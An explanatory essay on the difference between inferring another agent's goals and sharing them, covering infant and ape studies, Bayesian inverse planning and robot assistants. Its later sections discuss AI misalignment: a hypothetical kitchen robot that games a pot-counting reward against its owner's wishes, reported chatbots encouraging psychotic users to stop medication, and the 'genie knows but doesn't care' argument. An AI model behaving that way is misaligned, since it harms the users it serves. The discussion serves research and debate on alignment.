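# Understanding a partner's goals and sharing joint goals in cooperative agents

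## The question and the terms it needs

Cooperative agents, whether people, animals or machines, have to work out what their partners want, and sometimes they also pursue a goal together with those partners. People tend to conflate the two in everyday talk. Developmental psychologists, philosophers of action and AI researchers distinguish them, and a good deal of their work is about whether an agent that understands its partner's goals well will come to share them for that reason alone.

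Ana is in a kitchen, making either soup or salad. Anyone who wants to help can fetch her the soup pot or the salad bowl. The right one is worth +10 to her and the wrong one -10, because it is in the way and she has to put it back. Tonight she is making soup, and one of three people might be with her. An onlooker has seen the leeks and the stock and knows Ana is making soup, but does nothing to help. A fetcher also knows, and brings her the pot. A fellow cook is peeling potatoes because she and Ana agreed that afternoon to make soup together.

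All three may have the same beliefs about the soup. The onlooker could even be the best informed. He might be certain, while the fetcher only thinks soup is 80% likely and so expects bringing the pot to be worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 10 = +6 to Ana. Unlike the onlooker, the fetcher has a goal of his own, which is that Ana gets what she wants. The fellow cook's goal is that she and Ana make the soup. The fetcher and the fellow cook might look the same at the moment the pot lands on the stove, but they act differently when something changes.

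| | Ana stops halfway | A neighbour brings finished soup | The helper finds a better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | Revises his guess about what she wants | Expects her to stop cooking | Keeps it to himself |
| Fetcher | Checks whether she still wants the pot, then puts it away | Is content, since Ana has her soup | Mentions it and leaves the choice to her |
| Fellow cook | Asks what is wrong, tries to bring her back, perhaps does her chopping for a while | May be disappointed, and suggests they make something else | Proposes a change to their plan, and expects a say in it |

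No single column is enough to identify a fellow cook. A fetcher who wants a bowl of soup for himself will also urge Ana back to the stove, so he would look like a fellow cook if we considered only that. Unlike a fellow cook, though, he will be happy with the neighbour's soup.

### Goals, intentions and preferences

The test with the neighbour resembles one that Tomasello, Carpenter, Call and colleagues (2005) described in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. Michael Tomasello is a psychologist who has spent decades comparing young children with great apes, and much of the later debate stems from this article. In the example, a child walks up to a closed box with a pair of new scissors. She may want the box to be open and be using the scissors only as a means, or she may want to cut it open herself with the new scissors. Someone could find out by opening the box before she gets there, which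 would please her only if she just wanted it open. Tomasello and colleagues add that a goal can also include another person, as when an agent wants to open the box together with somebody.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents and acts to bring about, which can include the agent's own action or a joint action. Tomasello and colleagues model this on control systems. A thermostat has a reference value (say 25 degrees), a heater or cooler that it can switch on, and a sensor that registers whether the room matches the value. An agent with a goal likewise compares, acts and checks until the world matches the goal. They reserve the word "goal" for the representation inside the agent and call the state in the world, such as an open box, the desired result.

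An intention is a goal together with the plan the agent has chosen for reaching it. Ana's goal is soup, and her intention is to make it by softening the leeks and adding stock. Observers need both notions because the same movement can serve different intentions. Someone cutting up a box may be opening it or making kindling, and chopping a carrot fits soup and salad equally well. A goal can also be a means to a further goal. Ana chops the carrot to make soup, and she makes soup to give her sister the dinner she promised. If the leeks turn out to be rotten, an observer who knows that Ana wants soup may still not know what comes next if he doesn't know that a salad would please her sister just as much.

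A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes, including outcomes it is doing nothing to bring about, so preferences are broader than goals. Ana might like risotto better than soup but have no rice in the house, and nobody could learn that preference from watching her make soup. Goal inference means working out an agent's goal from what it does, says or looks at, and preference inference extends this to the agent's whole ranking. To calculate with a ranking, theorists and engineers usually turn it into a reward function, which gives each outcome a number (economists use the closely related utility function). The +10 and -10 in the kitchen example are a very small reward function.

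These numbers measure what the pot is worth to Ana, but not whether anyone else cares. The onlooker could know her reward function exactly and still act on his own, which gives no value to her soup. Knowing another agent's goal is also at least as useful to a rival as to a friend, so he could use what he knows against her and hide the pot.

### Helping and joint goals

Helping means acting so that another agent reaches a goal that remains that agent's own. The fetcher is helping Ana, and he still would be if she paid him. Making the soup is her goal, so if she decides not to make it, he has nothing left to help with.

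A joint goal, also called a shared goal, is harder to define. It requires more than two people having the same goal and knowing it, because two people can each want the box open, each know that the other does, and still race to be the one who opens it. For Tomasello and colleagues, it also requires more than each person wanting the two of them to open it together. Each must want the other to want this too. If I suggest that we go to the cinema, for example, I want you to come because you want to, not because your mother forced you. They do allow for mixed cases, such as a partner who goes along reluctantly because she has other things to do.

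In the encyclopedia entry *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) says that participants have a joint goal when each has the goal that they act together, and they know together, in common ground, that they both have it. "Common ground" is the psychologists' term for what philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

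To share a joint goal, partners must also know together that they share it. Suppose Ana had left a note saying "soup together tonight?" and her fellow cook had read it and liked the idea, but Ana never found out whether she had seen it. Both women now want to make soup together, but Ana can't count on anyone to peel the potatoes, and she might sensibly start on a salad for one. If Ana had asked across the kitchen table and the other cook had said "yes", each would have known that the other had heard the exchange. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, make the same point about attention, arguing that two people looking at the same thing at the same time are attending to it jointly only if they also know together that they are doing so.

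Partners with a joint goal can do different things. When two people cook together, one may peel while the other stirs, but each has to fit her part to the other's. Tomasello calls the skills and motivation involved, including joint attention, "shared intentionality". Philosophers disagree about what makes an action shared, and some would add conditions to this definition or use different ones.

### The 2005 hypothesis and the view it replaced

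In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues argued that great apes understand a good deal about intentional action. Apes understand that others have goals, keep trying after a failure, and act on what they see, yet they do not take part in activities with joint goals. Understanding what others are doing therefore can't be sufficient for doing things with them, and Tomasello and colleagues proposed that humans also have a motivation to share goals, experiences and activities with others. They further proposed that each human partner represents both roles in a joint activity at once, as if from above, and so can swap roles or help with the other one. On their account, the understanding and the motivation develop together in human infants over roughly the first 14 months of life.

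This was a change from the view in *Cultural learning* twelve years earlier, where Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) had argued that apes and humans differ in how they understand others. They argued that how children can learn from other people depends on how the children conceive of people, beginning with the idea of an intentional agent, someone who perceives and intends things. Chimpanzees raised among humans seemed to have a simple form of this idea, but Tomasello and his colleagues concluded that other chimpanzees did not. The researchers were already confident that chimpanzees don't truly collaborate, but they attributed this to a failure of understanding too, because they believed a chimpanzee could not think of its partner as someone who was thinking about it.

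A change in how experimenters tested apes overturned the older view. According to Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, nearly all of the early tests had required an ape to cooperate with a human, for instance by following a pointing finger to hidden food, and the apes mostly failed. His group then had chimpanzees compete with each other for food, and found that subordinate animals knew what a dominant rival could and could not see. After more results of this kind, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, called the evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals and intentions solid, although they found no evidence at that time that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

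The gap between ape and human cooperation remained and needed another explanation. Tomasello recalls a workshop in Leipzig where the philosopher Margaret Gilbert talked about two people going for a walk together. One says "want to take a walk?", the other says "okay", and from then on neither can wander off without consequences. It seemed to him that accounts like hers might connect the differences his group kept finding. Some later experiments look a lot like the first column of the table above. When an adult partner stopped halfway through a task, one- and two-year-olds tried to bring the adult back, while Tomasello and Carpenter report that three young chimpanzees never did.

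Critics dispute both halves of the hypothesis, that apes understand goals and that they do not share them. Tomasello (2018) calls the two groups "scoffers" and "boosters". The scoffers think that apes in these experiments only read behaviour and have no grasp of goals. If they are right, apes are not evidence that understanding can exist without sharing, and the 1993 view is more plausible than its proponents now think. The boosters think that experiments on captive apes underestimate what apes do together. If they are right, apes may well share goals, so they would again not be evidence of understanding without sharing. In his encyclopedia entry, Tomasello concedes that the dispute is unresolved, but asks the boosters why, if apes do all this, it has not led them to anything like human culture.

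The argument also has a gap. If apes understand goals but don't share them, then understanding goals is not enough for sharing them, but the missing piece could be some further kind of understanding rather than motivation. Tomasello and colleagues said that nobody had good tests of whether apes grasp how others choose between plans, which a cook needs to understand when deciding with a partner who peels and who stirs. They also considered language as the missing piece and rejected it, because talking to someone already requires reading and sharing intentions. The claim that understanding goals is not sufficient is therefore better supported than the hypothesis that a motivation to share supplies the rest.

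The distinction between inferring, helping and sharing doesn't depend on what the evidence shows. The onlooker, the fetcher and the fellow cook would be in three different states of mind even if every chimpanzee shared goals with its partners.

### The same question about machines

A machine in Ana's kitchen has watched her for months and predicts with high accuracy whether she is making soup or salad. It may still do nothing to help her, since it may be there only to forecast her shopping. If it fetches the pot every time, it is helping Ana but not yet cooking with her. Whether it could be a fellow cook, and what it would have to represent and want in order to be one, is a further question that better predictions alone won't answer.

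Some researchers already describe their aims in terms of partnership. In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want machines that are partners in thought as well as tools for thought, systems that "think with us". In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that AI research could learn from the series of increasingly complex agents that evolution produced on the way to humans, who form shared agencies and coordinate them through language. Other researchers have built formal models, such as assistance games, in which the machine's reward depends on what the person wants. This gives the machine a reason to bring the pot, but we need more argument to show that the machine and Ana are then making soup together.

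A factual question and a design question are easy to confuse here. The factual question is whether working out what another agent wants brings any motivation to pursue it, alone or together. Experiments can help answer it, but applying results from apes and toddlers to machines requires care, because evolution and upbringing gave those animals and children motives that no engineer chose. The design question is which of the three helpers people should build.

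The design question would remain open even if the factual question were answered. If inference alone brings no motivation, designers have to add some and decide which. Psychologists count it as a sign of real partnership when a child tugs at the sleeve of an adult who has stopped playing. But Ana may not want a machine to keep pressing her to finish the soup after she has decided to go to bed.

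## How one agent infers what another wants

The onlooker in Ana's kitchen has to infer her goal from what she does and says. How well he can do that depends on what he understands about actions in general. In a 2005 article, Tomasello and colleagues distinguished three levels of this understanding. At the lowest level, an observer sees that Ana is animate, meaning that she moves by herself, and learns from experience what she usually does. He expects her to reach for the pot because she reached for it last night. At the next level, he understands that she is pursuing a goal. He expects her to pull harder if the cupboard door sticks, to watch what happens, and to stop once she has the pot. At the highest level, he understands that she chooses between plans for reasons. If she takes a small pot when the big one is dirty, he sees that the dirty pot may explain her choice, so he doesn't conclude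 that she prefers small pots.

An observer who only recognises animate movement can predict very little outside familiar situations. Understanding goals lets him predict what Ana will do in some new situations, and understanding plans lets him do so in many more. Tomasello and colleagues argued that infants reach these three levels of understanding in this order, at roughly 6, 9 and 14 months.

### From animate movement to goals

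In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two objects until they lost interest. She then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other object than when it took a new path to the old one, which suggests they had expected it to keep reaching for the same object. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, call this the benchmark test for goal-based understanding of action, and note that dogs show a similar pattern. Tomasello and colleagues, however, thought six-month-olds could do this just by knowing that people move by themselves and tend to stick with an object for a while, without knowing that a person who misses the object will try again.

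Experiments with obstacles give better evidence. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a large dot that jumped over an obstacle to reach a small dot. Once the infants had got used to this, the researchers removed the obstacle. Infants of 9 and 12 months regained interest when the large dot made the same jump. They did not when it went straight to the small dot, although they had never seen it move that way. Six-month-olds did not regain interest in the jump. The older infants apparently saw the straight path as consistent with the earlier jumps, because the large dot was still reaching the small one as efficiently as it could.

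Even so, the large dot always reached its goal. When an agent succeeds, as Völter and colleagues point out, its goal matches the outcome, so an infant might be responding to the outcome alone. Researchers therefore study failures, in which the infant never sees the result the agent wants. Children of 15 months and older who watch an adult try and fail often produce the result the adult wanted, using their own movements. Accidents are useful for the same reason. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017) describes a study in which 14- to 18-month-olds imitated an adult's action more often if she had said "There!" than if she had said "Whoops!", though the words themselves may have partly caused the difference.

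### Unwilling or unable

*Unwilling versus unable*, a well-known study by Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, tested whether infants can tell an adult who won't give them a toy from one who can't. A woman passed toys to infants across a table but sometimes failed to hand one over. She was either unwilling, teasing the infant with the toy or keeping it to play with herself, or unable, dropping it or failing to get it out of its container. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the difference.

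The infants went without the toy in both cases, so the outcome can't explain why they reacted differently, but the woman's movements might. Legrain made these as similar as possible by using a gutter that a toy could roll down to the infant. When the experimenter sat still in both conditions, 13-month-olds reacted the same way to both. When she acted on the gutter in both, they looked away more often and for longer if she was unwilling. Infants of this age seem to need to see some action to tell the two conditions apart.

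Call, Hare and colleagues, in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, gave chimpanzees a similar test with food. A person passed fruit to them through a hole in a transparent panel. In some trials he was unwilling to give it and pulled it back, and in others he was unable to because he fumbled it or the hole was too small. Without any training for this, the chimpanzees did more and left sooner when he was unwilling than when he was unable.

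Taken separately, each measure differed significantly between teasing and only one kind of inability. Völter and colleagues report that the 12 chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the person teased them than when something blocked the food, but not significantly more than when he was clumsy. They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the food. With 12 animals, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, but the study is less decisive than the usual summary suggests.

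Other species also behave differently in these tests, including capuchin monkeys, horses, grey parrots and Tonkean macaques. In the macaque study, a person either moved a raisin back and forth near an open hole (unwilling) or knocked it against a shutter that closed the hole (unable). Canteloup and Meunier (2019), in *Correction*, reanalysed their data after learning of statistical errors. Their revised abstract still reports that the 15 monkeys grabbed at the food more when the person was unwilling and begged more when she was unable, but it no longer mentions threats or signs of frustration. Monkeys might well behave this way if they understood only that a raisin can't pass through a shutter.

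The most careful test has been with dogs. In an earlier experiment, the person had said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and pet dogs may know what usually follows such sounds. Völter and colleagues therefore had the experimenter stay silent and keep a neutral expression. They tested 96 dogs across two experiments and tracked the dogs' bodies in three dimensions with software, so that the result would not depend only on people scoring videos. The dogs were still more impatient with an unwilling person, but afterwards they showed no measurable preference for either experimenter.

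Many kinds of animal pass this test, which could mean that they understand goals or that they have learned which human movements usually come before food. On its own, passing is therefore weak evidence of goal understanding. The case for apes is stronger because it also includes other tests. Some show that chimpanzees competing for food take into account what a rival can see. In another, a person deliberately put a marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children more often chose the box marked on purpose. Canteloup and Meunier add that a later study did not find this preference in chimpanzees, though another, with a slightly different procedure, did.

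### Why she did it that way

The main evidence for the highest level is an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Half saw her do this while she held a blanket around herself, and half saw her do it with her hands free. When the infants got their turn, 69% of those who had seen her with her hands free used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The infants seem to have reasoned that the adult had little choice when she was holding the blanket, but must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free.

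Tomasello and colleagues knew of only this one demonstration in young infants, so the highest level rested on less evidence than the one below it. They also described a related result about attention, in which an adult looked toward three objects, two of which she had already played with, and said "Oh, wow! That's so cool! Can you give it to me?" Infants of 12 and 18 months handed her the object that was new to her, although they themselves had seen all three before.

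Good tests for apes were lacking in 2005. Canteloup and Meunier cite one later study in which chimpanzees showed an effect like the one with the light, and another that found no such effect. But we can learn little from a chimpanzee's failure to imitate, because apes tend to copy the result of an action and ignore how the demonstrator achieved it.

### Inverse planning

Researchers can describe these inferences with a calculation called inverse planning. Planning goes from a goal to an action: Ana wants soup, so she takes an onion. Inverse planning goes backwards. The observer assumes that Ana acts more or less rationally, works out how likely each possible goal would make the action he has seen, and combines this with how likely he thought each goal was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the combination:

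P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Suppose the onlooker starts with no idea whether Ana is making soup or salad, so he gives each a probability of 0.5. She takes an onion, which he expects with probability 0.8 if she is making soup and 0.2 if she is making salad. Then she boils water, which he expects with probability 0.6 for soup and 0.1 for salad.

| What Ana does | Weight for soup | Weight for salad | Probability of soup |
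|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes an onion | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 |
| Boils water | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 |

The strength of an action as evidence depends on the ratio between its likelihoods under the two goals. Even if Ana is making soup, she is less likely to boil water than to take an onion. But boiling water is stronger evidence of soup, because it is six times as likely for soup as for salad, while taking an onion is only four times as likely. Taking the onion raises the odds of soup from 1:1 to 4:1, and boiling water then raises them to 24:1. The expected value to Ana of fetching the soup pot rises from 0 to +6 and then to +9.2.

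*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a common definition of acting "more or less rationally", in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The value is how good the action is for the agent's goal, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. Suppose Ana is making soup and can reach for an onion or a lettuce. She takes the onion with probability 0.8 when β times the onion's advantage in value is about 1.39. Doubling β raises the probability to 0.94, which makes reaching for the onion stronger evidence that she is making soup.

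The experiment with the light fits this pattern. An adult who only wants the light on will probably use her head if her hands are busy, so infants who see her do so learn nothing about whether she prefers using her head. If her hands are free, using her head is a strange way to turn on the light, which makes it more likely that she had a reason for doing it that way. The calculation describes what a good observer should conclude, but it doesn't show that infants reason this way.

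An observer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be wrong, because he can only choose among the goals he has thought of. If he considers only soup and salad, he will be 96% sure of soup after seeing Ana take an onion and boil water. But both actions also suggest pasta. If he had given soup, salad and pasta equal chances at the start, and thought that Ana would take an onion with probability 0.8 and boil water with probability 0.9 when making pasta, he would put soup at 39% and pasta at 59%.

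He can also be wrong about what Ana thinks he knows. Fisac and colleagues simulated a robot helping a cook who wanted one of four recipes. When the robot interpreted her actions as if she assumed it already knew the recipe, the pair made the right meal 46% of the time with a fairly reliable cook (β = 5). With a very unreliable cook (β = 1), they succeeded 24% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the cook chose her actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot took this into account, they succeeded 97% of the time at β = 5 but only 29% at β = 1.

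In a simpler simulation, a cook wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that considers why she waited can infer that she wants soup, because a cook who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach. However, the simulated cooks behaved as the robot's model assumed.

### From goals to reward functions

A helper who knows that Ana is making soup tonight still knows little about what she would like tomorrow. To work out her preferences, he can use the same reasoning to infer a reward function instead of a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

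Suppose Ana makes soup on five nights and salad on two in one week. If she chooses noisily, as above, the observer looks for rewards that would lead her to choose soup about five times in seven. That happens when β times the difference in reward between soup and salad is about 0.92.

Many reward functions will fit Ana's behaviour. Adding 100 to the reward of every dinner changes none of her choices. A reward function that gives everything zero fits any behaviour if the observer requires only that no other action would have been better. Other cases are harder to spot. Ana may make soup because she likes it, because she wants to use up the leeks, or because the stove warms the kitchen. All three explanations could predict the same week of dinners, and their predictions would differ only in other circumstances, such as a hot evening with no leeks in the house.

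Errors are also hard to tell from preferences. If Ana salts the soup twice, she may like it salty or she may have forgotten that she had already salted it. An observer who assumes she never makes mistakes will conclude that she likes salt. The week of dinners has the same problem. If β is 1, the difference in reward is 0.92, so Ana chooses fairly carefully but doesn't mind much which she eats. If β is 0.1, the difference is 9.2, so she much prefers soup but is bad at choosing it. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so watching another year of dinners would not help. But a helper should act differently in the two cases, because stopping Ana as she reaches for the lettuce would be a favour if she much prefers soup and a nuisance if she doesn't mind much.

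The observer needs other evidence, such as what Ana says or how she reacts. Tomasello and colleagues noted that disappointment often follows a failure, while surprise often follows an accident. The studies with clumsy experimenters also test whether animals and infants can tell intended outcomes from unintended ones. A chimpanzee that treated every movement as a choice would conclude that the experimenter wanted to drop the fruit.

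### Goals that are not on a list

Most methods for robots have started from a fixed list of possible goals, which was the weakness in the pasta example. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose the goals instead in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, BALI, uses what a person says ("I want a sweet, healthy breakfast") and does (such as fetching oats and fruit) to keep a scored list of plausible dishes. It adds and removes dishes as the person continues.

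BALI can also ask questions. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit when one has a probability of 50%, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.24 bits at 96%. The robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. If the penalty for interrupting Ana were 0.5 bits, the robot would have a reason to ask after she took the onion but not after she boiled water. When it asks, it picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether she wants something warm or chilled.

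Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations in which a cook stated two preferences and then made one of 30 recipes. The robot had no list of recipes. Without questions, BALI's best guess of the dish was right at 57.5% of the steps, hardly better than the 56.7% of a method that used only dialogue. But the robot made far fewer mistakes with BALI, 4.9 per meal against 13.4 with the dialogue-only method, probably because BALI chooses actions by their total usefulness across all the dishes it considers plausible. Most of the improvement in identifying the dish came from asking questions. With an average of about two questions per meal, BALI's best guess was right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model, and mistakes fell to between 3.1 and 4.1 per meal.

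The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so these results don't show whether BALI can tell errors from preferences. The researchers also tried it on a real robot, but only three times, with people from their own group who said their actions aloud. One participant asked for something quick and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending while there were still ingredients to fetch.

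### Whose goals the probabilities are about

All these methods produce a probability distribution over another agent's goals or reward functions. When the onlooker reaches a probability of 0.96, he has learned something about Ana. He calculated that number with Bayes' rule from his prior beliefs and his idea of how cooks behave, without using his own goals.

An agent therefore needs some other reason to fetch the pot. In BALI, the designers supplied one by having the robot choose the actions that best fit the person's likely goals and stated preferences. Animals may also understand something without acting on it. *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"* (Yamamoto, 2021) describes chimpanzees that have the cognitive basis for some social behaviours but don't perform them in everyday life.

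## Whether understanding a goal motivates an agent to pursue it

The onlooker in Ana's kitchen is 96% sure that she is making soup, and he stays in his chair. He hasn't made a mistake. Still, many people expect that an agent who understood someone's goals really well would start to care about them. A short argument suggests that this doesn't follow:

1. Inferring what Ana wants gives an agent a belief about what she wants.
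2. An agent can use that belief to help her, to hinder her, or for nothing at all.
3. So something other than the belief decides which of these it does.

Hardly anyone would dispute that inferring a partner's goal produces a belief about that goal. The disagreements are about whether the same belief is compatible with helping, hindering and indifference. If so, understanding a goal is not enough to motivate an agent to pursue it.

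### One belief, three weights

Suppose a helper's utility is w × (Ana's expected reward) − (his effort), where w is how much he cares about her reward relative to his effort. Fetching either the pot or the bowl takes 1 unit of effort, and doing nothing takes none. If the probability that Ana's goal is soup is 96%, her expected reward is +9.2 from the pot and −9.2 from the bowl.

| Weight on Ana's reward | Soup pot | Salad bowl | Nothing | What he does |
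|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 9.2 − 1 = 8.2 | −9.2 − 1 = −10.2 | 0 | Fetches the pot |
| w = 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Stays in his chair |
| w = −1 | −9.2 − 1 = −10.2 | 9.2 − 1 = 8.2 | 0 | Fetches the bowl |

An agent can understand a partner's goal without being motivated to pursue it. Suppose a woman making dinner needs a pot. One man brings her the pot to help, and another brings a bowl to hinder her. The second man must understand her goal as well as the first does, because if he guessed wrong, he could help her by accident.

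When a helper's weight is small, an observer can mistake a better understanding of the partner's goal for a new concern for her. Suppose a man's weight, w, is 0.12, and he will fetch the pot only if it is worth more than 1 to him. When he is 80% sure of soup, the pot is worth 6 to Ana and 0.72 to him, so he doesn't get up. At 96%, it is worth 9.2 to her and 1.10 to him, so he does, though his weight hasn't changed. Any w above about 0.109 would have been enough at that point. If w had been 0, he would have stayed put no matter how much evidence he had, and if it had been −0.12, he would have fetched the bowl on the same evidence.

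In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues modelled a social agent's reward as a weight times the other agent's expected reward, minus the cost of its own action. The agent is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. They showed 20 adults short videos of a large and a small figure in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one and, in half the scenarios, move a boulder that might be in the way. The adults judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. Across all four goals the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a simpler model that used only visual cues such as distance and movement.

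The large figure in this model predicts what the small one will do even when the large one wants only the flower. So the model can represent an onlooker who understands another agent's goal but gives it no weight. However, the experiment tests how adults interpret behaviour, so we can't learn from it where the weights of real agents come from. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used a related model to study how 10-month-olds judge helpful and unhelpful acts.

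An observer can also infer how much weight an agent gives to others' goals. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes Bayesian methods that use behaviour from several groups to estimate both how altruistic each agent is and what it finds rewarding for its own sake. Observing more than one group might help separate the two. A man who brings Ana the soup pot may care about Ana or may just like soup. If he brings the salad bowl when he is with someone who wants salad, his taste for soup can't fully explain his behaviour.

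### Rivals and enemies

Chimpanzees often seem to use what they know about others for their own benefit. They are skilful with rivals but failed in early cooperative tests. In one of these tests, described by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), two people pointed, but only one had watched the food being hidden, and the chimpanzees followed both indiscriminately. In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) ran four experiments using cooperative and competitive versions of two kinds of task. The chimpanzees were more skilful when competing in both tasks. Hare and colleagues (2006) also found that chimpanzees hid their approach to food from a human competitor.

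A chimpanzee that takes a banana from a rival may simply want the banana and give the rival's reward no weight, rather than wanting the rival to go hungry. Knowing what the rival can see still helps it get the banana. Competition therefore gives an agent with w = 0 a reason to use what it knows about others, which Ana's onlooker lacks.

Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) discuss the alternative hypothesis that chimpanzees fail the cooperative tests because they don't understand that a person who points is trying to inform them. If so, the gap between their performance in competitive and cooperative tests is weaker evidence about their motives. The gap also isn't universal. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found the opposite of what we would expect if apes simply did better when competing. In one coordination game, chimpanzees and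 bonobos were markedly better at taking account of what a partner could see when they were cooperating. In a field experiment, chimpanzees were more likely to give an alarm call at a snake when their companions didn't know it was there.

Chimpanzees do not understand others solely as rivals. But the argument requires only that an animal sometimes understands another's goals or perceptions and uses that understanding for its own ends. The food contests seem to show this, unless the apes were merely reading behaviour.

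The usual human example is the psychopath, who can tell what others feel but isn't moved by it. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ethics lectures have no effect on someone who isn't motivated by morality or empathy. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of lacking empathy. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, notes that psychopaths typically have other problems too, including blunted emotions, poor emotional control and difficulty learning from punishment.

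The same person can care about a friend's pain and not an enemy's. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups showed an initial burst of empathic activity towards people on either side, but this activity then grew for their own side and fell for the other. People can also take pleasure in a rival's misfortune, which requires knowing that it is bad for the rival.

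### The genie that knows

Writers on AI risk have made the same argument about machines. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argues that a machine acts on the objective its programmers gave it at the start, when they understood human values imperfectly. Even if it later understands those values better than they do, it will still pursue that objective and have no reason to replace it with the one they intended. Bensinger was answering people who had reasoned that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what we mean, so we could just tell it to do what we mean.

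An agent can understand a partner's goal without being motivated to pursue it. For example, a kitchen robot that gets a reward for every pot it puts on the stove might learn over a few months that its owner, Ana, wants one pot and that six would annoy her. It would still bring six, because its reward depends on the number of pots.

*Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a more general version. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence can vary separately from what it ultimately wants. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine a person who can work out how to make many tiny titanium cubes, and does so because somebody pays for them. Another mind could do the same calculations but have them directly determine its actions, so that it made cubes for their own sake. Such a mind might also become better than people at working out which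 action is most moral. It could do very well in an ethics exam without using those answers to decide what to do.

The supplement gives chatbots as a current example. ChatGPT seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has encouraged some of them in their delusions and talked them out of taking their medication. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, also in the supplement, begins with a Reddit thread from April 2025 that drew over 1,500 replies, many with similar anecdotes. This shows that a system can state a principle in one conversation and fail to act on it in another. But a nurse who cares deeply about her patients might also fail to act on it if she didn't notice that one of them was psychotic. So failing to apply knowledge is weaker evidence of indifference than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

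### What the genie essay claimed

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people argued about what the essay had meant. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions as intended and to answer ethical questions sensibly. Some thought this should reassure researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, who had expected alignment to be very hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) sketches MIRI's reply that they had always expected machines to understand human values and had thought the hard part was getting machines to care about them.

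Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought understanding human values was the hard part, but he says it also expected trouble with what it called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, because a machine that understands our values might lie to us or keep silent. But GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. He thought this made value identification look easier than MIRI had suggested.

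Barnett also reads Bensinger's genie essay differently. He points out that the genie pursues the objective it was given too faithfully and doesn't care what its makers meant by it, although the essay's title suggests a genie that understands a request and ignores it. On this reading, the essay is mainly a warning about badly written objectives. That warning applies less directly to language models, since nobody makes one by listing everything it should value. The title also makes a stronger claim than the essay's argument supports, since the argument shows only that a genie might know and not care.

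Even if Barnett is right, the argument about weights still holds, and he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values. In the kitchen, his point would be that we can now ask the robot how much Ana would like one pot or six and get a sensible answer. That answer is worth attaching a weight to, but the robot's designers still have to attach it. They might also find that a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment isn't good enough for a machine that searches very hard for whatever scores highest.

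### Whether simulating a feeling brings the motive with it

In people, understanding Ana's goal may itself create a motive to help her, though the argument so far has treated a belief about her goal as no more motivating than a belief about the weather. To work out how Ana feels about a ruined soup, a person may have to imagine his own soup being ruined, which could be unpleasant enough to make him want to help.

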